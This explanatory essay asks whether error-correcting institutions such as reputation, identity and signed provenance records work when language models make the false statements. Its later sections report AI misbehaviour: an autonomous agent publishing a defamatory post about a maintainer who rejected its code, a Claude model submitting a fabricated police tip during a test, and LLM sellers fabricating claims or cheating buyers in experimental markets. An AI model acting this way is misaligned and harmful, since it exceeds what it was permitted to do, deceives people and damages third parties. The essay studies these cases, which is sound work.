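# Institutions that correct human error, and whether they work for AI

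## How institutions correct human error, and what they assume

Error-correcting institutions are the rules, bodies and practices by which a society finds false statements, assigns responsibility for them, and repairs or deters them. They include reputation, defamation law, professional licensing, editorial accountability in news, and correction by colleagues. All of them developed around human speakers. Language models, the AI systems that generate text on request, now produce many of the statements that people read and act on, and some are false. Whether the existing institutions can correct these errors depends on what they require of a speaker, which is easiest to see in a case without AI.

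### One false biography, five steps

On May 26, 2005, someone without a user account created a Wikipedia article about John Seigenthaler, a retired newspaper editor who had worked for Robert Kennedy in the early 1960s. The writer made up a claim that Seigenthaler had for a time been suspected of involvement in the assassinations of both Kennedy brothers, and added that "nothing was ever proven."

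Someone had to detect the false accusation, which stayed up for 132 days. Wikipedia's founder, Jimmy Wales, maintained that volunteers corrected mistakes within minutes. Seigenthaler (2005) complained in *A false Wikipedia 'biography'* that a volunteer who edited the page three days after it appeared only fixed a misspelling of "early".

Someone then had to find out who had written the entry. Seigenthaler found the IP address of the computer used and traced it to a customer of BellSouth, an internet provider. BellSouth would not name the customer without a subpoena, and to get one Seigenthaler would have had to sue an unknown defendant. Daniel Brandt, a book indexer with his own grievance against Wikipedia, got further. According to the New York Times story that Newswatch reprinted as *A Little Sleuthing Unmasks Writer of Wikipedia Prank* (2005), he linked the address to a delivery company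 in Nashville, emailed the company about its courier services, and found the same address on the reply.

The next step is judgment, which means deciding whether the claim was false and what its author intended. A court might have taken a year to do this, but Brian Chase, a manager at the delivery company, settled it by bringing a letter of confession to Seigenthaler's office. He had wanted to play a joke on a co-worker and had taken Wikipedia for "some sort of 'gag' encyclopedia", according to Page in *Author apologizes for fake Wikipedia biography*. As a consequence, Chase resigned from his job and became briefly notorious. Seigenthaler declined to sue and asked Chase's boss to keep him on.

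The record also had to be corrected. Wales had already erased the text on October 5, before anyone knew who wrote it, so the steps need not come in this order. But Answers.com and Reference.com ran programs that copied Wikipedia word for word without checking it, and their copies stayed up three weeks longer.

### Honest error and deception

Chase knew that what he wrote was false, while the volunteer who fixed the spelling and left the accusation in place made an honest mistake. Detection and repair help in both cases, because a false sentence has to be found and removed whatever its author intended. Tracing who was responsible and imposing consequences mainly help against deception and carelessness, by giving the next prankster a reason to stop.

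Punishing honest errors can backfire, because people who fear punishment hide their mistakes. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on who controls advanced AI, cites Toyota's rule that any assembly-line worker may pull a cord to stop the factory without being punished for it. It also mentions the surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing very sick patients. Judgment exists largely to tell honest errors from blameworthy ones, which is why a speaker's legal liability so often depends on fault, meaning their state of mind or lack of care.

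Many safeguards against honest error don't depend on assigning blame. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, list several: hospital staff write on the limb before surgery and count the instruments afterwards, casinos rotate their dealers, and bookkeepers enter every sum twice. Tracing an error to a person is still useful, not for punishment but for finding similar errors. A clerk who has botched one foreign invoice has probably botched others, so a checker who knows which clerk it was can review that clerk's other foreign invoices.

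### What the steps take for granted

Some of the five steps ask a good deal of the speaker. Between them they rely on six features of human speech.

- The speaker has a persistent identity, one that lasts long enough, and costs enough to replace, for past conduct to affect future treatment. Chase had one name and one home town.
- The speaker has something to lose. Rosenbacke and colleagues put this into their definition of control, and they separate answerability from accountability. A record of who decided what provides answerability. Accountability exists only if the explanation can lead to a correction, a remedy or a sanction.
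- There is a state of mind to inquire into: what the speaker knew, or should have known.
- Each statement takes some effort. A plausible lie costs a person time to write, which keeps the supply of lies within reach of the people who check.
- Errors are partly independent. A second reader helps because she does not share all of the first reader's blind spots.
- Errors cluster where knowledge ends. People go wrong mostly at the edge of what they know, and often they can tell, so their hesitation warns the listener.

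### How a language model comes to state a falsehood

A developer, the company that trains a model, starts by training it to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents. The finished model also writes one fragment at a time, choosing each according to how probable it is given the text before it. This basic procedure doesn't involve looking anything up, although an operator, the person or organisation that deploys the model, can attach a search tool. When the probable continuation is untrue, the model produces a hallucination, which is a false statement presented as fact without support in the model's sources.

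*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that the standard training objective produces errors even when every training document is accurate. The proof compares generating text with classifying statements as valid or invalid. Any language model can be used as a classifier, because the probability it assigns to a statement can serve as its answer. A model's error rate when generating text is at least roughly twice its error rate on this classification task. Generation is harder because it amounts to classifying every candidate sentence correctly.

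The result is strongest for facts that follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of obscure people. For these, the hallucination rate after initial training should be at least the share of facts that appear only once in the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least a fifth of them wrong. A model that always answered "I don't know" would go below this minimum. Later training can make a model give that answer somewhat more often, but most tests give credit for a lucky guess and none for admitting ignorance.

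A model states a wrong birthday as fluently as a right one. Asking the model how sure it is does not reliably show which one it has given, because, as *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) points out, the reply is also generated text. According to the paper, a model has learned how people express confidence, which differs from how often they are right when they express it.

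### Do AI errors scatter at random?

In January 2025, Schneier, a security technologist, and Sanders, a data scientist, drew a strong conclusion from behaviour of this kind. In an essay available in full on Schneier on Security, they wrote that AI errors come at seemingly random times, "without any clustering around particular topics". They argued that a model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats, and that it will be just as confident when wrong as when right. If so, AI errors lack the sixth feature on the list above, and human checkers lose much of what they rely on.

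The claim about topics has not held up. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) examined real conversations between people and chatbots and found hallucination rates of 60% for number problems and for dates, 36% for medical questions, and zero for a cluster of philosophy and legal definitions. Newer models are also uneven, but in different places. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, got 97.8% right on a single try. About 73% of all the models' wrong answers were failures to see what was in a picture.

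AI errors do cluster, but in places where people wouldn't think to look. Across 19 types of question, Kelly and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between human and model accuracy, so models tended to do badly where people did well. People were worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always solved. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest tasks for people and among the hardest for models.

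That figure deserves some caution because the researchers kept only questions that at least one leading model had got wrong, so a logic puzzle may have had to be hard for humans too to be included. *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, found evidence to the contrary. Model accuracy generally rose with human agreement. One mid-sized model, Aya Expanse 32B, solved 18% of the puzzles that all three human judgments had missed and 47% of those that all three got right. How well human difficulty predicts machine difficulty seems to depend on the task, and the prediction is worst for pictures.

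Schneier and Sanders are closer to right on a narrower point. They expect a person who makes one calculus mistake to make others, and this is barely true of models. Kelly and colleagues wrote their questions in families of four near-identical versions and ran each version six times. When a model failed, it mostly failed one version and solved the other three every time, which suggests that it didn't lack the underlying skill. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had an 80.5% chance of getting all sixteen of sixteen attempts at a family right, compared with 77.4% if its results on the versions had been completely independent. Finding one error is therefore little help in predicting where the same model will make its next one. Different models often fail on the same version, however, which makes one model less useful for checking another.

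Some of the randomness lies within a single question. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked models the same question at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the tendency to give the same wrong answer every time, and variance is the tendency to give different answers on different runs. Variance as a share of total error ranges from 0, where every mistake is repeatable, to 1, where none is. This share rose with the length of the model's reasoning in every setting tested. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, they were as inconsistent as smaller models or more so, though that trend was noisy. The models dated from 2025, but Kelly and colleagues found something similar in late 2026, with roughly half of the reliability shortfall coming from questions that a model sometimes got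 right.

Because an AI's errors can be erratic, a person who complains about a false answer may find that nobody can reproduce it. But Schneier and Sanders suggest that erratic errors can be remedied by asking the AI the same question many times in slightly different words and combining the replies, a method human witnesses would not tolerate.

Models' mistakes also look different from people's. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) sorted 620 hallucinated answers by type and found only one that matched the typical slips of Japanese writers: a dropped digit, a wrong unit, or a wrong character picked while typing. Models instead substituted a different number of the same length, or a different prime minister. Some of the sample came from a collection of deliberately induced errors, so the proportions are rough. Still, a misspelling of "early" at least drew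 an editor to the Seigenthaler page, and a model would have spelled the word correctly.

### Does confidence track accuracy?

The criticism that language models are always equally confident was close to fair for the models of the time. *Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements* compared people with GPT-4, a model from 2023, and found that people's confidence closely tracked their accuracy, while GPT-4's hardly changed. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), people answered 66% of questions correctly and thought they had answered 70% correctly, while models of similar accuracy overestimated themselves by far more. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, however, found that models judged their confidence about as accurately as people did, and that both were overconfident. Unlike people, the models did not consistently revise their estimates after seeing how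 they had done. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a 2026 survey of the field, reports the same weakness.

The best models have since matched a human tester at attaching probabilities to their answers. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and had them give a probability with each answer. It used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, so lower is better. An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Guessing at random among four options, with 25% confidence each time, scores 0.1875 on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, and the human tester scored 0.105, but this was a single volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. Five models scored worse than random guessing with 25% confidence,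 and the worst, a small and recently released Google model, scored 0.367.

AI models' willingness to leave a question blank has improved faster. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, built a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions that penalises wrong answers but not blanks. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reported that only three models gave more right answers than wrong ones. Artificial Analysis also measures the share of a model's non-correct responses that are wrong, rather than partial answers or admissions of ignorance. The lowest share that Artificial Analysis (2025) reported in November 2025 was 28%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was more than three times as high. A year later, on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the share was 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The questions had changed somewhat, but not enough to explain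 such a large drop.

These tests ask for a probability or reward models for declining to answer. Ordinary use does neither, so the old complaint still has some force there. When Kelly and colleagues looked at wrong answers, Anthropic's models had expressed doubt or offered an alternative in 39% of cases, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. They did not label the correct answers, so we can't tell whether the hedging was a useful warning or a habit of style. People aren't always candid about what they don't know either. When the same researchers asked about an event that never happened, three of four human raters named a real treaty.

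The gap may not be permanent. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the strongest case that it is, arguing that a generative model has no internal place where a claim can be "tested, withdrawn, or defended", but this seems too strong. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the models it examined contain well-calibrated information about accuracy, stored almost entirely apart from whatever governs the confidence they express. Steering the expressed confidence to match that information made it more accurate. In those models, at least, the warning signal existed but didn't reach the reader, and that is an engineering problem, which is more hopeful than a permanent gap.

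### Three verdicts

One of three things can happen to an error-correcting mechanism when a model writes the statement being checked. The first is that the mechanism still works unchanged, which happens when it depends only on the statement itself. For example, a reader can redo a sum or open a cited document without knowing who wrote the sentence.

For AI, accountability may work only through a person or company that bears the consequences of a false statement. A model has no job to resign from, but a developer, an operator or a professional who signs the text has a lot to lose. The copying programs of 2005 are a small precedent. Nobody could shame the software at Answers.com, but the company's executives removed the text when Seigenthaler asked.

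In other cases the mechanism must be rebuilt, because it depended on something that neither the model nor the company behind it provides. Auditors who treat one error as a guide to the next already face this problem. The answer can also differ between steps within the same institution. For example, its way of repairing errors may carry over to AI while its way of tracing them does not.

### Erosion, and the human baseline

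Sorting mechanisms in this way assumes that the human side stays as capable as before. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) doubt this in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, because they worry about AI failures that weaken the people and organisations who would have caught them. Their main mechanism is "calibration debt", a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance is justified. Each satisfactory answer makes the next check feel less necessary, and severe failures are too rare to restore the habit of checking. The organisation formally keeps a human reviewer, who no longer has the time or the evidence to object. The paper is a perspective piece and measures none of this. Its argument is plausible, and it implies that falling error rates could make the problem worse, since people who use a system that is nearly always right get little practice at catching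 its errors.

*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) starts from the premise that reliable knowledge depends more on finding and correcting errors than on preventing them. AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps, can spread an early mistake quickly by building on each other's work. But they can also continuously replicate and re-examine published findings, which human scientists seldom have time to do.

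AI should be compared with institutions as they actually work, which is imperfectly. In Seigenthaler's case, the volunteer editor missed the accusation, the internet provider sent form letters, and federal law shielded the websites from a libel suit over what a user had posted. The poster was traced because Brandt, a stranger with a grudge, took it up as a project. Wikipedia then stopped unregistered users from creating articles, but it did not verify the identities of those who registered, so Brandt expected the next prankster to be harder to find.

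## Reputation: what a speaker stands to lose

Reputation can work without a court, regulator or editor, because people remember how someone behaved, tell others, and treat that person better or worse next time. It deters lying only if losing their trust would hurt the speaker more than the lie would help. Economists study this trade-off as a repeated game, a model in which someone makes the same kind of choice many times and others can react to the earlier choices.

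### When honesty pays

In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) worked out the trade-off for firms that promise high quality. In their model, no court enforces the promise, and managers put no value on honesty for its own sake. Customers can't judge quality before they buy, but if a firm cheats one customer, all of them find out and stop trusting it.

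The threat of losing future sales isn't enough to keep a firm honest in an ordinary competitive market. Competition pushes the price of a good product down to what it costs to make, so the firm earns nothing extra from future sales and loses nothing when they disappear. Klein and Leffler concluded that customers have to pay a premium above the competitive price, which gives the firm a stream of income that it would lose by cheating.

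A simplified version of their condition needs three quantities. Let g be the one-time gain from deceiving a customer, π the premium per sale that a good name earns, and δ the weight the seller puts on the next sale compared with this one. δ is below 1 because later money is worth less and the next sale may never come. Honesty pays when

g ≤ δπ + δ²π + δ³π + … = δπ/(1 − δ)

If π is $10 and δ is 0.95, a good reputation is worth $190, so a deception that brings in $100 is unprofitable. If δ drops to 0.9, the reputation is worth only $90 and the same deception becomes profitable.

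Klein and Leffler also had to assume a limit on how much a cheating firm can expand its output. At an interest rate of 5%, a premium high enough to keep firms honest exists as long as cheating doesn't raise output by more than 20 times. That assumption was safe for makers of appliance motors, but it is less safe for software that can write thousands of product descriptions overnight.

### Cheap new names

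In a footnote, Klein and Leffler assume that a disgraced firm cannot start again in the same industry under another name. Suppose instead that a seller can buy a new identity for $5 and earn the premium again after three sales without it. Deceiving a customer then costs the seller about $32: the $5 fee plus three lost premiums, worth $9.50, $9.03 and $8.57 at the time of the deception. The $100 deception is therefore profitable, and the seller can repeat it. If the fee stayed at $5, customers would have to withhold the premium from every newcomer for 14 sales to deter it.

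Honest newcomers would suffer too, and Friedman and Resnick (1999), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, proved that there is no good way around this. They modelled a large population whose members meet in random pairs and either cooperate or cheat, with the history of every identity open to all. In each round a fraction α of the players leave and newcomers replace them. If players must keep their identities, punishing recent cheats produces almost complete cooperation. If they can change identities for nothing, and a few players are malicious or make mistakes, the best that the population can do is have newcomers accept some bad treatment from established players. The average payoff, as a share of full cooperation, is then at most

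1 − α/(2 − α)

The loss is about 5% when a tenth of the players are replaced each round, and 14% when a quarter are. High turnover is normal for AI agents, which operators can create and delete at will.

Charging for identities only partly helps. Friedman and Resnick point out that a fee large enough to deter rich cheats also shuts out honest people with less money. They preferred identifiers that each person can obtain only once, which requires someone to check who each person is.

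### What a good name earned on eBay

Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, measured the premium for a good reputation in a real market. One of them, John Swanson, was an established dealer in vintage postcards with a feedback score above 2,000 and a single negative comment. He paired similar lots, then used a random device to choose which lot in each pair to sell under his usual name and which to sell under one of seven new identities with no history. He gave all buyers the same service and the same information in the listings, although the page designs differed.

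Across 198 pairs, Swanson sold 63% of the lots listed under his established name and 56% of those listed under new names. After allowing for unsold lots, the researchers estimated that buyers would pay the established seller 8.1% more, or $1.23 on a lot at the median price. The result only just passed a one-sided significance test. Swanson's former customers may explain part of the difference, since they accounted for 24% of the bidding on listings under his established name and 11% on those under the new names.

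The researchers then bought lots from some of their own new identities and left one or two negative comments on each. In 35 further pairs, sellers with these comments sold 14 lots and sellers without them sold 16, a difference that could easily be chance. The comments had no apparent effect on prices either. The researchers suspected that buyers looked at the overall score without clicking through to the comments. The sample was small, but the result is a poor sign for a system that relies on people noticing bad conduct.

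A premium of $1.23 per sale can keep a seller honest if he has many sales ahead and buyers stop paying it when he cheats. If he values the next sale at 95% of this one (δ = 0.95), the premium makes his reputation worth about $23. But a dealer who lists dozens of lots a week should value the next sale almost as much as this one, and with δ at 0.999 his reputation is worth about $1,230.

### Whose name suffers when AI is wrong?

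Suppose a travel agency's chatbot invents a refund rule, and a customer posts the answer online as advice to others. Blame could fall on the model version, the developer that trained it, the agency that operates the chatbot, or the customer.

A model version can acquire a reputation, and copying makes that reputation more informative. All the copies share the same training, so a test of one is evidence about the rest. But copying doesn't give the model a reason to behave well. A copy that starts each conversation without memory of the last one cannot connect a bad rating with the behavior that earned it. Replacement is a further problem because a successor may keep the product name but behave differently. A known retirement date also removes the future interactions that the theory of repeated games relies on. Human sellers respond to this loss of future interactions. *Strategic Exploitation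 in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Cabral and Hortaçsu in which eBay sellers' negative feedback rose by 44% before they left.

The developer outlives its models and can't easily start again under a new name. But its reputation covers an enormous number of answers, so a single invented refund rule barely affects it. The travel agency is easier to hurt because it has fewer customers and they know its name. If it replaces the model, it keeps its own reputation, good or bad. An operator that nobody can identify, however, can open a new storefront as easily as the seller with the $5 identity. For this reason, *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* argues that accountability should rest on identifiable people or organisations that operate agents, backed by records of what the agents did.

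The customer who posted the answer is in much the same position as anyone else who repeats a falsehood. If he posted under his own name, his friends will remember the mistake, whatever happens to the model. He may blame the AI, but how far that excuses him depends on whether his readers expected him to check the answer.

### Are developers' brands enough?

One could reply that none of this matters much, because companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have valuable brands to protect. They expect to sell so many answers that even a tiny premium on each one adds up. This holds only if users notice errors, blame the right company and switch to a competitor.

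The evidence on each of these is indirect. Errors are hard to notice when wrong answers are as fluent as right ones, and eBay's buyers apparently missed warnings that were one click away. Users may not know which developer to blame when the travel agency's chatbot doesn't name one. Klein and Leffler observe that when customers can't tell which firm made a product, a bad one damages the whole industry. A user who decides that "AI makes things up" penalises careful developers along with careless ones, and gives neither much reason to improve.

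Public testing makes up for some of this, because testers notice errors and assign blame for them. The improvement Artificial Analysis measured is what we would expect if developers were competing on accuracy, though they may have had other reasons for it. Public testing pushes developers to improve average performance on whatever the tests measure, but it does little to address a single false statement about one person.

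A deeper problem is that the victim of a falsehood may not be a customer. Seigenthaler, for example, was not paying Wikipedia, so he could not punish it by canceling a subscription. A company protecting its brand has a reason to care about its customers, but about other people only if their complaints reach those customers. The reply is therefore plausible for errors that customers discover, such as a nonexistent refund rule, and weak for the rest. A study that followed chatbot users after a false answer, and recorded whom they blamed and whether they left, would be better evidence than the size of the brands.

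### When the customers are AI agents too

People have also begun using AI agents to buy things, and these agents may be worse than people at punishing dishonest sellers. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 act as both experts and customers in a market for services like car repair. Four experts competed for four customers over 16 rounds. Each customer had a large or a small problem, and only the expert knew which. An expert could cheat by giving the cheap treatment to a customer who needed the expensive one, or by charging for work it hadn't done. In some markets each expert kept the same label, so a customer could avoid one that had cheated it, while in others the labels changed every round.

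Fixed labels had small and inconsistent effects. Experts told to maximise their own payoff planned to cheat almost always, with or without fixed labels. Their customers together earned $55 over the 16 rounds when they could identify the experts and $160 when they couldn't. They would have earned $102 by staying out of the market. Experts with no stated objective cheated slightly less when customers could recognise them, and their customers earned $184 instead of $103. In both cases the customers mostly looked at prices and kept returning to low-priced experts who cheated them. Reputation had more consistent benefits in earlier experiments with people. Instructing the experts to care about fairness or about the total payoff of both sides nearly eliminated undertreatment and overcharging.

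Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, tested whether a better-designed penalty would change the sellers. They used four older models, which wrote listings for real products while competing with one another. Fabrication rates were between 63% and 80% even when the instructions told the models to be honest. The platform couldn't check the claims and saw only complaints, some of them mistaken. It lowered a seller's rating each round by

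c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

Here D is the share of buyers who complain, and τ is a threshold of about 7.5%, set just above the rate at which satisfied buyers complain by mistake. The seller's current rating, r, runs from 0 to 1, and c and λ set the severity of the penalty. With λ at about 3.6, each complaint above the threshold penalises a top-rated seller 4.6 times as heavily as a bottom-rated one. This offsets buyers' tendency to scrutinise trusted sellers less. Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91% under a flat penalty.

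The penalty protected buyers by reducing dishonest sellers' sales, but alone it hardly changed what the models wrote. Fabrication fell only when software also inserted a note after each drop in rating, telling the model to watch its reputation and sales and to reconsider its behavior. When the note stayed in memory, fabrication fell by about 60 percentage points in the two worst models and by 17 and 34 points in the other two. Without memory, the models went back to fabricating whenever their ratings recovered.

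Yang and colleagues interpret this as self-interested honesty, since the note never mentions honesty and a neutral note at the same moments had no effect. But when a reminder appeared every round, the sellers became more honest even where lying carried no penalty. The wording of the note may therefore matter more than the lost sales, and the penalty may serve mainly to trigger the note. In practice someone would have to set up that trigger, and an operator whose sales are falling has a reason to, so the incentive would change the agent through its operator.

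The rule also fails when misled buyers complain barely more often than satisfied ones, which happens when people don't notice they have been misled.

### Public ratings for agents

Some developers have tried to give agents lasting reputations of their own. The largest attempt is ERC-8004, a standard for registering AI agents on blockchains, which are public ledgers that anyone can write to for a small fee. It launched on Ethereum on January 29, 2026, and defines one registry for identities, one for ratings, and one for independent checks of an agent's work. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected the identity and rating records from three blockchains (Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base) up to May 13, and found more than 170,000 registered agents and 150,000 ratings. The registry for independent checks was not yet running on any of the three.

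The ratings were close to worthless. Anyone could rate an agent without having used it, except its owner or authorised operator, and an owner could get round that ban by opening another account. At least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain came with no evidence of a payment or a task. The standard set no common scale, so some entries recorded scores out of 100 and others recorded revenue in dollars.

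The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero. Even with ratings capped at 100, the typical agent needed only one more perfect score to pass an average of 90. On Base, that rating cost about a quarter of a cent, while the median agent had received 70 cents in payments. On Ethereum, it cost about five and a half cents.

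Xiong and colleagues looked for fake reviewers by tracing where each reviewing account got its first money. Accounts that shared a source made up 59% of reviewers on BNB Smart Chain, 74% on Ethereum and 91% on Base. A shared source is circumstantial evidence, but the largest groups also gave the same scores and labels to long lists of agents. Removing the suspect ratings left 87% of the rated agents on Base with no ratings.

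This is the problem of cheap pseudonyms on both sides of the market, since reviewers are as easy to create as agents. The identities are also transferable tokens that keep their ratings, so a seller could build a good record and sell it to someone worse. Xiong and colleagues recommend accepting only ratings that refer to a real payment or task, and using medians rather than averages. They also suggest that reviewers put down a stake, which they lose if someone successfully disputes the rating.

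### Deposits that a liar forfeits

Sellers can put down money too. In the simulated market that Lei and colleagues built, AI sellers chose what quality to make and what quality to advertise, and buyers learned the actual quality only after paying. In one version, buyers could judge sellers only by their ratings. In another, a seller could also back a listing with a "warrant", a deposit held by the market. A buyer could challenge a warranted listing for a fixed fee, and if the advertised quality was false, the buyer received the deposit.

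Sellers running on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, exploited the market that relied on ratings alone. Warrants reduced the deception and left the whole market better off, including when the researchers put sellers under financial pressure. Lei and colleagues say this matches a 2025 experiment by Mehta and colleagues, in which the sellers were AI but the buyers were people.

The reason is easiest to see beside the earlier formula. If E is the deposit and q the chance that a buyer successfully challenges a false claim, lying does not pay when

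g ≤ qE

Deterring a deception that would gain the seller $100 requires a deposit of $100 if every buyer challenges, and $400 if only one in four does. The required deposit does not depend on δ. It works even if the seller is a copy with no memory or name that its operator will delete tomorrow, because the money has already been deposited. If the deposit is forfeited, the loss falls on whoever funded the agent.

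Like an entry fee, a deposit can exclude honest sellers who can't afford it. Friedman and Resnick, who mentioned forfeitable bonds in 1999, pointed out that a central authority also has to decide when a participant has misbehaved, and that people online often distrust such authorities. Misbehavior was easy to identify in the simulation because the program had access to the true quality of every product. For a claim like the one about Seigenthaler, someone would have to examine the evidence and rule on what happened in the 1960s.

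## Identity: tracing a statement to someone who can answer for it

A deposit deters lying only if someone can connect the lie to the account that holds the money. Other sanctions have the same requirement. Customers can't avoid a seller they don't recognise, and a court can't collect damages from a defendant nobody can find. Attribution means connecting a statement to the person or company that bears the consequences if it is false.

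Human institutions attribute statements in several ways, some stronger than others. A name lets people connect what someone says today with what they said last year. With a byline, a newspaper also vouches that a particular reporter wrote the story, so readers can blame the newspaper if the reporter doesn't exist. A signature shows that the signer accepted the text, which is why a bank wants one even when it knows who filled in the form. Legal personhood extends attribution to groups. A corporation can own property and be sued under its own name, and American states require it to appoint an agent with a street address to receive legal papers. People harmed by a corporation's statement can therefore sue the corporation without working out which of its 10,000 employees wrote it.

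Online statements are harder to attribute, as Seigenthaler found when he could trace an IP address only to an internet provider. When an AI writes the statement, one must also identify the person who set it running. Two incidents in 2026 ended very differently because of who that person was.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an account on the code-sharing site GitHub proposed a small speed improvement to the library, in response to a task labelled suitable for beginners. Willison (2026) noticed that the account's profile was full of crustacean emoji, a hint that it belonged to an agent running on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run AI agents on their own computers. Matplotlib requires that a human understand any new code, so Shambaugh closed the proposal. The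 agent, under the name MJ Rathbun, then published a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and hypocrisy. The post used personal information from around the web and some invented details.

When Shambaugh posted *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* on February 12, he knew which account had attacked him but not who ran it. No AI company could identify the operator, because OpenClaw agents run on private machines with a mixture of commercial and open models, and setting one up requires no proof of identity. He asked the operator to get in touch, anonymously if necessary. When he wrote his next post, nobody had yet claimed the agent, and about a quarter of the comments he had seen supported it.

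Activity records showed that the account had worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours into that stretch. Shambaugh took this as good evidence that software was doing the work, but he couldn't tell from the records who had started the software or what instructions it had been given.

Six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously. They called the project a social experiment, and denied ordering the post or reading it before publication. When the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator's only advice was "you should act more professional". The operator had switched between models from several companies, so no one company could see everything the agent did. The Decoder reported that the operator apologised, though Shambaugh thought the apology half-hearted.

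Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator had directed the attack, and a 5% chance that a human had pretended to be an AI. Part of his evidence was that the operator's statement had curly apostrophes, as if someone had typed it in a word processor, while the agent's posts had straight ones. These are one well-informed victim's estimates, and better ones would need logs that only the operator holds. The operator also had a motive to play down their own part.

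Nobody answered for the attack under a real name. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account became inactive, but the operator's reputation was never at risk. Shambaugh had found clues to the operator's location but kept them to himself to avoid a witch hunt. He contrasted the operator's anonymity with the case of Ars Technica, a news site that covered the story using quotations an AI had made up and attributed to him. Readers knew whom to blame, and the site admitted the error within days.

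People were writing malicious posts anonymously long before OpenClaw, and Brian Chase smeared Seigenthaler without AI. Agents differ partly in scale, since one person can run a hundred of them. The operator also may not know what an agent has published, so even a conscientious operator may fail to come forward.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. One page described an unsolved killing and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. The model filled in the form as if it were a witness who remembered "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. The page contained no description, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).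 Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited submitting forms.

The police did not trace this statement, because they didn't know it existed. Anthropic found it in its own test logs on September 28, as Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reported, and told the police on October 7. The police then searched the website's records, found the tip marked as spam, and confirmed that the site had never forwarded it to them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Two days later, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which described this and similar incidents without naming the organisations affected.

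The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The delay actually lasted 81 days, and 72 of them passed before Anthropic noticed anything. A rule requiring companies to report such incidents immediately would have shortened the delay by nine days at most. Earlier detection would have required Anthropic to watch the test as it ran, or the police to be able to recognise the tip as machine-written.

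Once Anthropic had found the log entry, attribution was easy. The company was both developer and operator, and it had a name and a reputation to protect. It cut its internal tests off from the live internet until it could confirm that its monitoring worked, and said that it was changing how it trained its models. But the police depended on Anthropic to check its logs and tell them what it found. If the tip had got past the spam filter, detectives might have looked for a witness who didn't exist, and they couldn't have told from the wording that software had written it.

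### Signed content records

Shambaugh asked anyone claiming to run MJ Rathbun to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This would have proved that the person controlled the account without revealing their name. Digital signatures work similarly. The signer keeps a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed that exact file.

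The best-known system of signed records is C2PA, a standard named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021. It attaches a record of provenance to a file, showing who or what made the file and how it was changed. A camera, editing program or AI generator writes a list of claims about the file, such as when it was made and whether AI was involved. It then computes a hash, a short string of characters that no longer matches if anyone alters the file, and signs the claims and the hash together. A certificate connects the signing key to the maker of the device or software. If someone later crops the picture, the editing program can add a new signed record that refers to the old one.

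A valid record proves that a particular device or program signed the file and that the file hasn't changed since. It doesn't prove who was holding the camera, because the current standard leaves personal identity to a separate, optional statement. It also doesn't prove that the content is true. A signed photograph of a staged scene is still misleading, and a company can sign a dishonest press release.

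Even the narrower guarantee, that the camera captured the image it signed, can fail. In September 2025, the photographer Adam Horshack showed that the multiple-exposure mode on Nikon's Z6III could make the camera sign an image it had not captured. Nikon suspended its authenticity service and revoked the service's certificates.

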